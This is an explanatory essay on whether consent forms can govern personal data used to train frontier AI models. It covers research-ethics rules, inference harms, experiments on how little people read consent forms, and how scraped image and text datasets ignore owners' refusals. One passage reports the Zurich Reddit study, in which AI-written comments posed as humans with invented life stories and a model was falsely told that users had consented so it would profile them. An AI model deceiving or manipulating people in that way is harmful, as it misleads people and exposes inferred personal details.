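# Can Consent Forms Govern the Use of Personal Data in Frontier AI Training?

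## What are informed consent and aggregate analytic harm?

Informed consent is permission that a person gives voluntarily after hearing and understanding what they are agreeing to. The idea comes from medicine and research on human beings, where a doctor or scientist first explains to a particular person what they propose to do to them. The explanation and agreement usually appear on a form. Companies that build AI models don't always ask for permission, but when they do, they also use forms, such as terms of service, a privacy notice, or a setting that stays on until someone switches it off. They train those models on text that contains a lot of information about private individuals. Whether their forms can govern how that data is used depends partly on what consent is supposed to do and partly on which harm people have in mind.

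Suppose a warehouse employee asks a chatbot to write a short email telling her manager that she is unwell and will be away tomorrow. She asks it to leave out the clinic, because the manager asked questions last time, and to sound relaxed, because this is her third Monday off since the summer. The chatbot drafts two sentences saying that she is unwell and will be back on Tuesday. The company that runs the chatbot now also has a record of the clinic, her Monday absences, and the fact that she does not trust her manager with the reason.

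### The parts of informed consent

The usual American source on informed consent is *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission completed in April 1979. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Tuskegee study both influenced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* recounts that in the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service followed untreated syphilis in Black men in rural Alabama from 1932 to 1972 under the guise of free health care. The commission grounded consent in "respect for persons". People can deliberate about their own goals and act on the result, and withholding the information they need to do so, without a compelling reason, is one way to disrespect that capacity. The commission found wide agreement that consent has three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Consent also involves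 the act of permission and the freedom to withdraw.

Information, or disclosure, covers the procedures, their purposes, the risks and expected benefits, and the chance to ask questions and to withdraw. For how much detail to give, the commission suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", someone who knows that the procedure is not necessary for their own care. It rejected two standards then current in medicine. The first, what practitioners customarily tell people, fails because research takes place where there is no customary understanding. The second, what a reasonable patient would want to know, is insufficient because a patient needs the treatment, while a research subject is doing someone a favour. The "reasonable volunteer" standard fits the employee quite well. She wanted help with an email, and training a later model on her request does nothing for that email, so if she contributes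 to the training, she does so as a volunteer.

The commission made the investigator responsible for finding out whether the subject has understood, by a test if necessary, and for taking more care over this as the risks grow. An "I agree" button shifts that responsibility to the user, and the company treats the click as proof of understanding.

Voluntary consent must be free of coercion, which is a threat of harm made to secure agreement, and undue influence, which secures agreement through an excessive reward or some other improper approach. The commission admitted that it could not say exactly where persuasion ends and undue influence begins. Requiring people to accept data terms before they can use a service falls in this unclear area.

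Permission is the act of agreeing, such as a signature, a spoken yes or a click. An opt-out arrangement skips this act and treats silence as agreement, so the company uses the data unless the person objects. Withdrawal means the person can stop later. In a drug trial she can stop taking the pills, but it is less obvious what would stop if the employee changed her mind after a company had trained a model on her request. The company can delete the conversation and leave it out of the next training run, but the conversation has already slightly affected the existing model.

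### Whom the Common Rule binds

US federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared regulation on human research, in 1991, and a revised version took effect in July 2018. According to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the rule applies to research on human subjects that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institutional review board must approve the research first unless an exemption applies. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution.

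A company that pays for its own training run is therefore normally outside the rule, whatever the run does with personal data. The company can also argue that it is building a product rather than doing research, which the rule defines as systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge.

The rule is less strict about public data, even for researchers it covers. If researchers have no contact with the people they study, those people count as human subjects only when the work involves identifiable private information. "Private" covers behaviour that a person could reasonably expect nobody to be observing, and information that a person gave for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect not to be made public. The employee's request to the chatbot looks private under that definition, but a post about the same illness on an open forum probably does not.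 Even when information is both private and identifiable, the rule exempts secondary research, meaning the reuse of existing material, if the material is publicly available. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* confirms that the rule does not cover research on private information that nobody can readily link to a person.

A federally funded scientist may copy thousands of forum posts without asking the people who wrote them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that visibility online does not imply consent, and adds that the agencies behind the rule have issued no formal guidance on internet research. The objection seems right, but it applies to academic researchers as much as to AI companies. The legal difference between the two is small for public text but large for private conversations, where a scientist would ordinarily need to go through a review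 board and a company would not.

Even there, the board may waive consent if, among other conditions, the study carries minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. HHS is also considering wider exemptions for some low-risk research, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*.

When the rule does require consent, the form must open with the main reasons for and against taking part, in language the subject can understand. It must also describe reasonably foreseeable risks. It may not make the subject waive legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. Drafters write legalistic consent forms like contracts, mainly to satisfy rules and limit liability, so the purpose of these forms is roughly what that last provision forbids.

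The closest research equivalent to the permission an AI company might seek is "broad consent", which covers storing identifiable information and reusing it in studies that nobody has designed yet. The storage and reuse may continue indefinitely. Under HHS's text, however, researchers who won't tell people about each study must say so on the consent form, and must add that the person might have refused some of those studies.

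### Where personal data enter training

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and software adjusts the numbers so that the correct fragment becomes a little more probable next time. Much of this text is web-scraped data, which developers or their suppliers copy automatically from public pages, as *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes. Personal data first enter here, and the data subject, the person whom the data are about, may be neither the author of the page nor the owner of the site. Developers then train the model further, on sample conversations and on scores for its answers, to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. This later training can include user data, which are the posts, uploads and conversations that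 a company holds because people use its service. The employee's request is user data of this kind, although a company can also use such data to pretrain a later model.

### Aggregate analytic harm

The familiar privacy harm is exposure. Someone breaks into the chatbot company's servers and posts the employee's conversation online. Or the model has memorised it, meaning that it stores the passage in a form that a stranger's prompt can retrieve. *Position* (2025), a paper which argues that memorisation is only part of the privacy problem, reports that the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. Common Crawl is a collection of web pages that DeepSeek, OpenAI and others have used. In all these cases, one can identify a specific item, ask how it got there and, with luck, delete it.

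Aggregate analytic harm is harm from what the analysis of pooled data reveals or makes possible. It can occur even if nobody exposes any individual item, and someone may deduce the harmful fact from data that does not contain it. Deducing a fact about a person that they did not state, such as their age, income or health, is called attribute inference, or inference for short.

One form of the harm is inference from a person's own accumulated data. Over a few months, the employee asks the same chatbot which cheeses to avoid, whether nausea passes by the third month, and how much notice a landlord has to give. Each question is harmless by itself, but together with the clinic and the Mondays, they suggest that she is pregnant, which she has told no one. Gathering this much information about someone used to take patience. According to *Position*, AI research tools can now gather scattered facts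 about a person, such as a former name or a childhood address, for less than a dollar a task. This is mostly collection rather than inference, but the collected facts can then be used to infer others.

Inference from other people's data requires much less information from her. Suppose thousands of other users have asked for sick-leave emails and some mentioned why they needed the leave. A model trained on their conversations can learn that short absences and vague wording tend to go with a certain condition. Her manager pastes her two-sentence email and attendance record into an AI tool and asks what is going on. The answer rests on what strangers disclosed, so it would be much the same even if she had refused every request to train on her data.

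Group harm affects people because they belong to a group that someone has learned something about, whether or not they supplied any data. For example, an insurer might find that warehouse staff on rotating shifts take more sick leave on Mondays, and raise the price of cover for all of them. The insurer has not deduced anything about any particular employee, but even one who is never ill and has never used a chatbot pays the higher price.

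A rough test for separating these cases is to ask what would have changed if she had kept her data to herself. If the deduction relies on her own accumulated data, nearly everything would change, since there would be little to deduce from. If it relies on other people's data, it still works as long as somebody has one piece of information about her to apply it to. With group harm, nothing would change. The cases overlap, since inferring pregnancy from a question about cheese already takes knowledge of other people.

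An inference does most of its harm when someone acts on it, and people have acted on such inferences for years. *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on the traces people leave online, cites work on inferring users' health, their employability and how much they should pay for a product. An inference can cause harm even if it is wrong. A manager who quietly passes over an employee for promotion because she seems pregnant harms her even if she actually has a bad back.

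Research ethics has treated harms of this kind inconsistently. The Belmont Report includes risks to families, to society at large and to special groups within it. Under the Common Rule, however, review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study. Group harm comes mostly from applying knowledge, so a board could follow the regulation exactly and never discuss it.

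The rule's text covers inference about individuals slightly better. Its definition of a human subject includes anyone about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information, and the agencies are supposed to reexamine the meaning of that phrase at least every four years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that they have not yet done so. It also quotes a 2012 proposal by Carpenter and Dittrich that boards should shift their focus from "human subjects research" to "human harming research", which would include looking for harm to people the researcher never deals with directly.

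### Two senses of "govern"

Consent can govern a use of data by authorising it, making permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person. It can also control the use by limiting what happens afterwards. In surgery these go together. If a patient agrees to an operation on the left knee, a surgeon who operates on the right one has both exceeded the permission and broken the limit.

A person can give informed consent to the use of her data without limiting what others later infer from it. Suppose the employee reads, understands and freely accepts a clause that lets the chatbot company use her conversations to improve its models. The company has her permission, but the clause sets no limit on what anyone may later deduce with the improved model, about her or about other people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large web-scraped dataset, points to one reason.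 Developers build general-purpose models without a settled purpose, which runs counter to the data protection principle that whoever collects data should specify the purpose. If the consent form names no definite purpose, it gives no limit against which to judge the company's later use of the data.

A form can also limit what a company does without authorising it. Suppose the terms promise that the company will delete conversations after thirty days and never pass them to advertisers, and the employee clicks without reading. Her click is poor evidence of informed consent, though the law may allow the company to proceed on some other ground. The promise still limits the company if someone enforces it. Research forms can contain similar limits. Under the Common Rule, investigators who collect identifiable private information must tell subjects either that it might be used in future studies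 without new consent once identifiers are removed, or that it will not be.

In research, much of the control over data comes from arrangements around the consent form. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns general-purpose AI models of brain data, says that participants should consent when researchers collect the data, and that a data-use agreement should set conditions for whoever later uses the data from a repository. This is harder to apply when developers pool decades of datasets that different teams gathered for different purposes and under different protocols. An old consent form may still permit some uses, but it is hard to say which of the original limits apply to a model trained on the pooled data. The employee's request provides even less control because it has no data-use agreement. Any limit on what people may deduce with the finished model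 has to come from the company's own policies or the law.

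## How well do consent forms work in online research?

Research consent has stricter standards than the permission AI companies ask for, but online both usually present a person, alone, with a page of text and a button. Researchers are supposed to make sure that people understand the text, and several teams have tested whether they do, often by hiding an experiment inside the consent step of another study. Most people skim the form or skip it. Some redesigns improve understanding, but mostly of the study's procedure. A person can understand what a researcher will ask them to do without knowing what their answers might reveal once someone combines them with other data.

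### Why the forms read like contracts

In a clinic or laboratory, a researcher explains the study and answers questions, and the signature on the consent form records that this happened. In *Beyond the EULA*, Hutton and Henderson (2017) describe how institutions developed largely standard forms that let their researchers meet the requirements of ethical review, and how nobody was there to explain the forms when studies moved online. Participants were left with something close to an end-user licence agreement (EULA), the legal text that people accept before using software.

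Incentives probably explain much of the length of consent forms. A review board mostly judges the document, so it can easily spot a missing paragraph about data storage and send the form back, but a paragraph that no participant reads causes the university no trouble. *Enhancing comprehension of online informed consent*, a 2024 experiment with 749 American adults, invited comments on consent forms, and some people replied that the process seemed to exist only to protect the university.

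According to Hutton and Henderson, when laws such as Britain's Data Protection Act of 1984 made companies ask before reusing customers' details, they generally did it with a tick box on a paper form. The box moved to the web largely unchanged, while the uses of data it covered grew from junk mail to almost anything. Drafters often word the terms to leave the company as free as possible to collect more data, share them and link them to other sources. That is partly why companies' terms are long, whereas a university's form is long because the university wants to show that it complied. Hutton and Henderson also cite an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which people joining a social network accepted terms that included handing over their first-born child.

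### How little people read

*Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate* (Cummings, Zagrodney and Day, 2015) tested whether people would refuse to join a study if they knew their data might go into a public repository. The researchers advertised an unpaid psychology survey on Twitter and randomly gave each person one of two consent forms. The forms were identical except for two sentences under confidentiality, which warned that the researchers might have to make the data public to publish their work.

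Nobody clicked "do not consent", whether or not they saw the open-data warning. Of the 906 people who opened the link, only 278 completed any of the study, so some of the others may have refused by closing the page. Among those 278, people who saw the warning were no more likely to drop out than people who didn't.

The reason became clearer when the researchers tested people's memory of the form. Of those whose form contained the open-data policy, 36.7% said they recalled seeing it, but so did 34.1% of those whose form did not contain it. Including the policy therefore seems to have raised recall by less than three percentage points, and the rest looks like guessing.

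Cummings and colleagues then repeated the study with 38 new people and a timer on the form. The forms were 481 and 554 words long, and people spent an average of about 26 seconds on them. Adults usually read English prose silently at around 240 words a minute, so reading a whole form carefully would have taken two minutes or slightly more. In 26 seconds, someone reading at that speed would have got through about a fifth of the text. The times ranged from three seconds to three and a half minutes, so at least one person may well have read everything. A few slow readers probably raised the average, and the typical participant probably spent less than 26 seconds.

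The sample of 38 people recruited through social media was small and odd, but other studies found similar results. *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Ghandour and others in which 65% of people spent less than 30 seconds on an online form of more than 800 words. Across the three experiments in *Uninformed Consent?* (2018), 348 undergraduates repeatedly failed to read the forms thoroughly, whatever the format.

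When Cummings and colleagues explained the study afterwards and asked participants directly about the open data policy they had missed, 24.1% said they would be less likely to join a study with such a policy, and about as many said they would be more likely to. Several worried about later uses of the data. One wrote that "even in aggregate and anonymized the data could be traced back", which is one risk of pooling data. Others objected that agreeing to one study did not mean agreeing to every future one. People are supposed to consider these issues when they read a consent form, before they decide, but these participants raised them only after they had agreed.

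### Trials of better forms

Improving a consent form's appearance, the easiest remedy, made no significant difference to reading or comprehension in one experiment. Perrault and Keating (2017), in *Seeking Ways to Inform the Uninformed*, randomly showed 547 people one of seven versions of a form, with changes such as wider spacing, bullet points, bold type and diagrams. Participants mostly said they wanted shorter forms with the important parts highlighted, and Perrault and Keating suggested cutting whatever is the same in every study.

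Perrault and another colleague later tried a 71-word form. People liked it, but on average they still understood only about half of it. In an interview titled *Is 'Informed Consent' an Oxymoron?*, Perrault said that participants could ask to read more about the study, but none did. About 15% said they appreciated having the choice.

Interactive forms work better. *Enhancing comprehension of online informed consent* compared six versions of a form, including a short one, one with special formatting and one written at the reading level of a nine-year-old. Only the two interactive versions, which took people through the form page by page and asked questions along the way, raised comprehension, and they raised it by a large amount. The test consisted of seven factual questions, such as who was running the study, and the questions in the interactive forms may have coached people for this kind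 of test. Participants knew the study was about consent forms, so they had more reason than usual to pay attention, but only 39.1% said they had read the whole form.

Xiao and colleagues went further and replaced the form with a chatbot called Rumi. They recruited 238 people for a survey on problematic social media use. Half read an ordinary form, and the other half went through the same text section by section with Rumi, which invited questions. Rumi matched each question to a database of prepared answers, because a language model writing freely might get them wrong. The researchers had expanded the database with GPT-3, an early large language model, and checked the answers by hand.

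To measure attention, they planted two strange phrases in the text, one about an orange cat in a video and one about a blue background, and later asked people to pick out the colours. Only 26 of the 238 got both right. Rumi's group averaged 0.76 out of 2, and the other group 0.51. They also tested comprehension with questions about the procedure, the risks, and what to do in situations such as withdrawing from the study. Rumi's group got 61% right and the other group 46%.

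People spent an average of 7.75 minutes with Rumi and 1.24 minutes with the form. Because the experiment compared the whole chatbot with the whole form, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the conversation and how much from the extra time. People asked Rumi 449 questions, and more than a quarter of those about the study itself concerned risk ("Will my information be safe?"). Rumi answered 389 of the 449, and a current chatbot would probably answer more.

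People who used Rumi also trusted the researcher more to handle their data properly, with an average rating of 5.60 out of 7 compared with 4.92 in the other group, although both groups received the same promises about data. Better understanding and the chatbot's friendly manner may each explain some of the extra trust. Xiao and colleagues warn designers not to let such a chatbot persuade people to take part, but a company that wanted more users to agree to training would have a reason to ignore that warning.

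In *Social Annotation Valence*, Balestra, Shaer and colleagues (2016) also found that presentation can affect trust, though their evidence is weaker. They showed 149 people a consent form for a study that would map their genomes, with positive, negative or mixed comments in the margin that supposedly came from earlier readers. People who saw positive comments trusted the organisation slightly more than people who saw negative ones, and felt slightly less informed than people who saw mixed ones. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance. The researchers asked people whether they felt informed and whether they felt they had understood the form, but did not test their understanding, and the experiments on reading give little reason to rely on such self-reports.

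Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues (2024) ran the largest trial, reported in *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall*, within a Swedish trial of a phone-based programme for people who wanted to drink less. They randomly assigned 2,437 people to two groups. One group saw all the information on a single page, and the other had to click on links to read how the researchers would handle personal data and analyse the results. Participants did not know about the comparison, because asking for their consent to it would have spoiled it. About 90% of each group agreed to take part.

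Two months later, just over half of the participants answered questions about what they remembered reading. Among them, 30% of those who had seen the single page and 40% of those who had seen the version with links did not recall reading anything about personal data. Only 7% overall remembered whom to contact with a complaint about data handling. One person wrote, "I did not read, I just wanted to get started."

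Two months is a long time to remember a data notice, and Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson and colleagues think people may well have understood it when they agreed. But their questionnaire included no false item to catch people who were guessing. Since a third of one group in Cummings and colleagues' study remembered a policy that wasn't there, the Swedish figures may overstate what people remembered. The effect of the links also matters outside research, because websites commonly put the details of data use behind links.

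Careful design can therefore help people learn more of what is on the form, but it slows them down. The tests measure whether participants know who is running the study, what they will do and how they can leave. Xiao and colleagues came closest to asking about the consequences of sharing data, with a question on how to protect one's privacy after a data breach. A participant could answer that question correctly without realising that a researcher might infer her health or income from answers that mention neither.

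### Asking about each piece of data

Data mining, the statistical analysis of large datasets to find patterns, is harder for a consent form to cover because the useful patterns are often unknown when people agree. In *Beyond the EULA*, Hutton and Henderson judge consent for data mining by three standards. Legibility means people can understand what data is being collected, why, and what conclusions have been drawn about them. Agency means they can act on this, for example by refusing, withdrawing or correcting a false conclusion. Negotiability means they can reconsider their consent when the use changes, for example when a company links its data to someone else's.

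A single form at the start does badly on all three, so Hutton and Henderson favour asking again as circumstances change. But repeated requests soon become tiresome. They also cite an objection by Steinsbekk and others, who argue that asking people about every reuse makes them responsible for judging whether each study is ethical, when review boards are better placed to do it.

In an earlier experiment, *I Didn't Sign Up for This!*, Hutton and Henderson (2015) tried to reduce the number of questions. They drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that each setting has its own norms about where information may go. For example, patients expect doctors to use what they tell them for treatment, so a doctor who gossips about a patient's illness violates the patient's privacy. Hutton and Henderson reasoned that if most people in a setting share the same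 norms, a few questions might be enough to tell whether a particular person shares them.

They asked people to share up to 100 items from their Facebook profiles, such as photos, status updates and liked pages, with researchers running an imaginary study of how emotions spread on Facebook. One group ticked a single box that covered everything. A second group decided on each item separately. The third group tested the contextual method. They also answered item by item, but software compared their answers with those from an earlier survey. Once someone's answers about photos, for example, clearly followed or clearly departed from the norm, the software stopped asking about photos and filled in the remaining answers. Everyone then reviewed the items marked for sharing and removed any they were unwilling to share. Each method's accuracy was the percentage of those items that people kept.

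Of the 109 people who completed the first round, 38 were in the contextual group. Average accuracy was 99.3% with a question for every item, 92.7% with the contextual method and 91.2% with a single tick box. The contextual method still asked people 67.2 questions on average, which is a lot for a gain of 1.5 percentage points over the tick box. The full set had 81.9 questions on average, so the reduction was 18%. (Hutton and Henderson report 21.9%, but they seem to have divided by the smaller number.)

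The method did much better for the 27.7% of people whose conformity showed up within six questions. It was at least 96.5% accurate for them, with 41.1% fewer questions, but that result probably rests on very few people, given the size of the group. The paper also treats a low p-value as a sign that a person conforms. In this kind of test, a low p-value normally means that two sets of answers differ, so either the description or the method seems to be reversed.

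The single consent box did better than Hutton and Henderson expected, perhaps because the participants were mostly young, many had links to a university, and the hypothetical recipients of the data were academics. However, participants' first-round choices often failed to predict what they were willing to share a week later, whichever method had recorded those choices. This weakens the case for relying on one click for years.

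Hutton and Henderson say that their measure does not show whether people understood the purpose of the research or the implications of sharing. The measure also concerns single items, so a person can approve a photo, a liked page and a check-in one after another without having to consider what the three suggest together. The contextual method itself infers a person's willingness to share from a few answers and other people's habits, then treats that inference as permission.

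Showing people their own data may be more effective than asking them more questions. Hutton and Henderson describe an experiment by Morrison and others in which participants saw a personalised picture of what a study had collected about them so far. These participants left earlier, which suggests that the original form had kept some of them in the study longer than they would have liked.

### What researchers do and what users expect

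Most research on social media involves no such choices. Hutton and Henderson looked at 505 papers that used social network data and found that only 28 described how the researchers had obtained consent. *Beyond the Belmont Principles* (Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab, 2016) surveyed 263 researchers who work with online data. Only 22% thought informed consent was always necessary, though the share rose to 52% for studies that collect personal information and 65% for those that collect potentially sensitive information. 35.6% said they had never used online data without consent, and 34.8% said they did so often or very often.

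In the survey, neither field nor method explained much of the disagreement about ethical standards, although some researchers interviewed beforehand had suggested that standards depended on a person's discipline or on whether they worked in industry. Researchers also disagreed about whether consent is possible in large studies. They agreed much more about what to do after collecting data, and 91.5% said that researchers should remove people from a dataset on request. This policy helps people who know they are in the dataset, but people whose posts were collected without contact usually don't know.

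A few answers went beyond consent. One researcher's personal code included not exposing people by "inferring features that they have not personally disclosed". That rule addresses attribute inference more directly than most consent forms do, and it would protect people who never saw a form. Review boards rarely insist on consent for public posts. In a later survey by some of the same researchers, most board members who responded thought public data did not require consent.

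Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users for a paper published in 2018 and found that few had known that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. Their views also depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the results would appear. Someone may be happy for strangers to read a tweet but object to a researcher including it in a study of depression. The survey shows that posting something publicly is poor evidence of agreement to research. It doesn't show that these users would read a consent form, and the experiments suggest that most would not.

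### Two experiments without consent

In 2012, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University changed the mix of positive and negative posts from friends in the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users, to see whether this would change the tone of what the users wrote themselves. The users did not know about the experiment. When the paper appeared in 2014 and caused an outcry, the researchers argued, as Cummings and colleagues recount, that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which users accept when they join.

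The Facebook study treated agreement to the site's terms of service as informed consent. Hutton and Henderson point out in *Beyond the EULA* that the terms did not mention research at the time, and that Facebook added it later. Even if the terms had mentioned research, that would not have told users that researchers might try to alter their mood. The study also had no way to exclude children or people with depression. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had provided the data.

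From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some comments included invented life stories, such as a rape survivor's. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the people who replied thought they were arguing with a human. A university ethics committee had reviewed the experiment and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The team went ahead without asking for anyone's consent, arguing that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently.

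That argument resembles the Common Rule's condition that a study could not practicably go ahead without a waiver. It can be a good reason to waive consent in a harmless study, but it doesn't show whether the study is harmless.

The Zurich study also used attribute inference. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The users had chosen to post their opinions publicly, but not to give a stranger a profile of themselves to use in an argument against them. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the team later decided not to publish the results.

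### When an unread form does little harm

Most online studies are unlike these two. Someone who skips the form for a ten-minute personality survey probably loses nothing, and Perrault and Keating say it is unsurprising if people don't read the forms for studies no riskier than daily life. In the 2024 experiment with 749 adults, about one in ten of those who explained why they had skimmed or skipped the form said they saw no risk. One said that reading it carefully would be "a waste of my time".

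A participant in the Swedish alcohol trial gave a better reason: "I am expecting that you follow research ethics." It is sensible to rely on a competent board's review of a study, just as most people eat in restaurants without inspecting the kitchen.

People can also slow down when a decision looks serious. Participants in Balestra and colleagues' study spent an average of about six to eight minutes on the form about mapping their genomes, depending on which comments they saw. Of the 46 who saw mixed comments, 26 refused. Participants were well paid and had just completed a tutorial on genetics, so this is close to the best case. But Xiao and colleagues cite a study in which 69% of patients about to have surgery signed the consent form without reading it carefully.

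This defence of unread forms works when the risk lies in what participants do during the study and a review board has assessed that risk. It is much weaker when the risk comes from later analysis, because people judge a study by what it asks of them. A request for a genome sounds serious, but a request for a postcode, gender or date of birth would not make anyone stop and read the form. Yet Cummings and colleagues cite a finding that those three details together are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

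In 2006, researchers on a Harvard project called "Tastes, Ties, and Time" began collecting the Facebook profiles of a class of students without their knowledge, and later released the data with the names removed. According to Vitak and colleagues, outsiders identified the university and some of the students within days. Hutton and Henderson explain that the size of the class helped identify the university, and that some students were the only ones in the data with a particular background. Details such as home state and ethnicity, which were hardly secret on campus, identified students only because the researchers had put everyone's details in one file.

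The defence also depends on a review board, and a company's training run normally doesn't have one. A user who clicks "I agree" because they assume someone responsible has checked the plan may be wrong. The warehouse employee's request for a sick-leave email looks even more harmless than a personality survey, and she has no more reason to read the consent form than a survey participant does.

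## What consent lies behind web-scraped training data?

When a developer copies people's words and pictures from the web, those people usually see no sign of it, because the copying happens between computers. Unlike participants in an online study, they get no consent form. They have a few ways to refuse, but most of these are available only to whoever runs the website.

### From a web page to a training set

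Suppose a colleague photographs the warehouse employee at the staff Christmas party and posts the picture on a public blog. The caption names her and jokes that she has turned up on a Monday for once. She is the data subject, her colleague uploaded the picture and owns the copyright, and a blogging company hosts it.

Two audits from 2025 examined a dataset that could easily contain such a picture. CommonPool, which the DataComp research project released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion captioned images. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, CommonPool's curators started from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022. Before Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, copies a page, it reads the site's robots.txt, a text file in which the site's operator states which parts of the site each named crawler may visit. The blogging company could have kept the picture out by banning CCBot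 in that file or by requiring a login. The employee could only have asked her colleague or the company to take the picture down, if she knew about it.

The curators then extracted the address of each image and its alt text, the description that websites attach for people who can't see the picture. They did not keep the address of the page, so anyone who wants to check its terms of service has to find the page first. They downloaded the images, discarded duplicates and sexual material, and marked faces for blurring. A watermark or copyright notice could have worked as a refusal only if the curators had screened for one.

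CommonPool is a table of image addresses and captions and doesn't include the images themselves. Users run a script to fetch the images from the original sites, which gives each host another chance to refuse. By default, the script obeys a "do not crawl" tag on an individual image but ignores the site's robots.txt, so a host that has banned crawlers from its whole site would also have to tag every image. Hugging Face, which distributes the table, also works with a tool that lets people search for their own material and remove it, but people who have never heard of CommonPool won't use it. None of these refusals affects the training run once a developer has its own copy of the images.

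Users have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times. The curators meant CommonPool for academic research, though the licence covering the table allows commercial use. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether any current frontier model was trained on CommonPool. CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an earlier collection that the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen used in part. The audits are therefore reasonable evidence about image scraping in general, but weaker evidence about what any one company does today.

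### How often owners had refused

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of refusal in two random subsets of CommonPool, of 12.8 million and 128 million samples. They kept only the samples that had English captions and images they could still download, which left 4.8 million and 47.7 million.

The first search for copyright notices covered captions, text visible in the images, and the metadata that cameras and editing software attach to a file. It found notices in 2.56% of the smaller set and 2.55% of the larger, which projects to about 122 million across CommonPool. Nearly nine in ten of the notices in the smaller set were in the metadata, which few viewers see and which a camera can fill in automatically, so many may not reflect a decision about AI or about anything else. A missing notice isn't permission either, since American copyright protects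 a work without one.

Watermarks are more deliberate. The researchers checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106, or about 11%. Software could not reliably detect them. On a measure that combines missed watermarks with false alarms, one detector scored 97 out of 100 on a standard test but 47 on the CommonPool images, because it tended to mistake any text for a watermark. LAION-5B comes with a watermark score for each image, which a developer might use to exclude watermarked images. In a sample of 1,308 images, the score at its usual threshold missed about half of the watermarked ones, and about two-thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark.

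Lee and colleagues read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which together account for about 45% of the English samples. About 60% of the images from those domains came from ones whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from ones whose terms also rule out AI. At least a quarter of all the English samples therefore came from domains that prohibit scraping, not counting the thousands of smaller sites whose terms the researchers did not read. However, these may be the wrong terms to check, because many of the domains only store and deliver images for other websites. Amazon's storage terms, for example, do not show what a photographer who rents space there would allow.

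The robots.txt results show that an explicit refusal can fail. Among images from sites whose robots.txt mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93.1% came from sites that banned it entirely. The figure was 88.8% for CCBot and almost 100% for Anthropic's ClaudeBot. These percentages exclude sites that never mention the crawler. Of all 1.13 million images in the robots.txt analysis, a little under half came from sites that banned GPTBot entirely. A few large hosts probably account for much of this. Sites that mentioned ClaudeBot supplied 224,200 images, and sites that mentioned Google's image crawler supplied 224,268. These totals are so close that they very likely come from the same host or hosts.

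None of those bans stops someone who downloads CommonPool, because the download script does not identify itself as GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot. Only a rule addressed to all crawlers would apply to the script. Of the images from sites with such a rule, just 3.9% came from sites where it blocked the whole site.

Lee and colleagues were surprised to find so many bans on CCBot, given that Common Crawl respects robots.txt. They suggest that site owners added the bans after Common Crawl had copied their pages. If so, the published table kept directing people to these sites after the owners had withdrawn permission.

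### From blocklists to a shared signal

*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, tracked the growth of crawling restrictions on the sources of large text collections used to pretrain language models, including C4. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt restrictions covered about 5% of all the text in C4 and more than a quarter of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Longpre and colleagues also found that a site's terms of service often contradicted its robots.txt. Site operators were trying to control how their text was used with a file designed to control access, and they had to name each new crawler separately.

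Since then, the main effort to replace these blocklists has been at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its AI Preferences working group is trying to create a standard way for sites to state what others may do with their content. The work has been slow. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, and a final round of review did not produce consensus, according to a summary of a later IETF meeting.

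*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's August draft, defines two uses that a site can allow or disallow, AI training and search. Anyone who receives a preference may choose whether to follow it, and the draft doesn't specify how to treat a site that states no preference. Its definition of training covers only models that generate synthetic content. A company could therefore respect a site's "no" and still train a model on the site's posts to estimate which job applicants are likely to fall ill, as long as the model produced only a score. The wording was still changing in the autumn, but a definition like this one protects people who sell writing and pictures much better than people worried about attribute inference.

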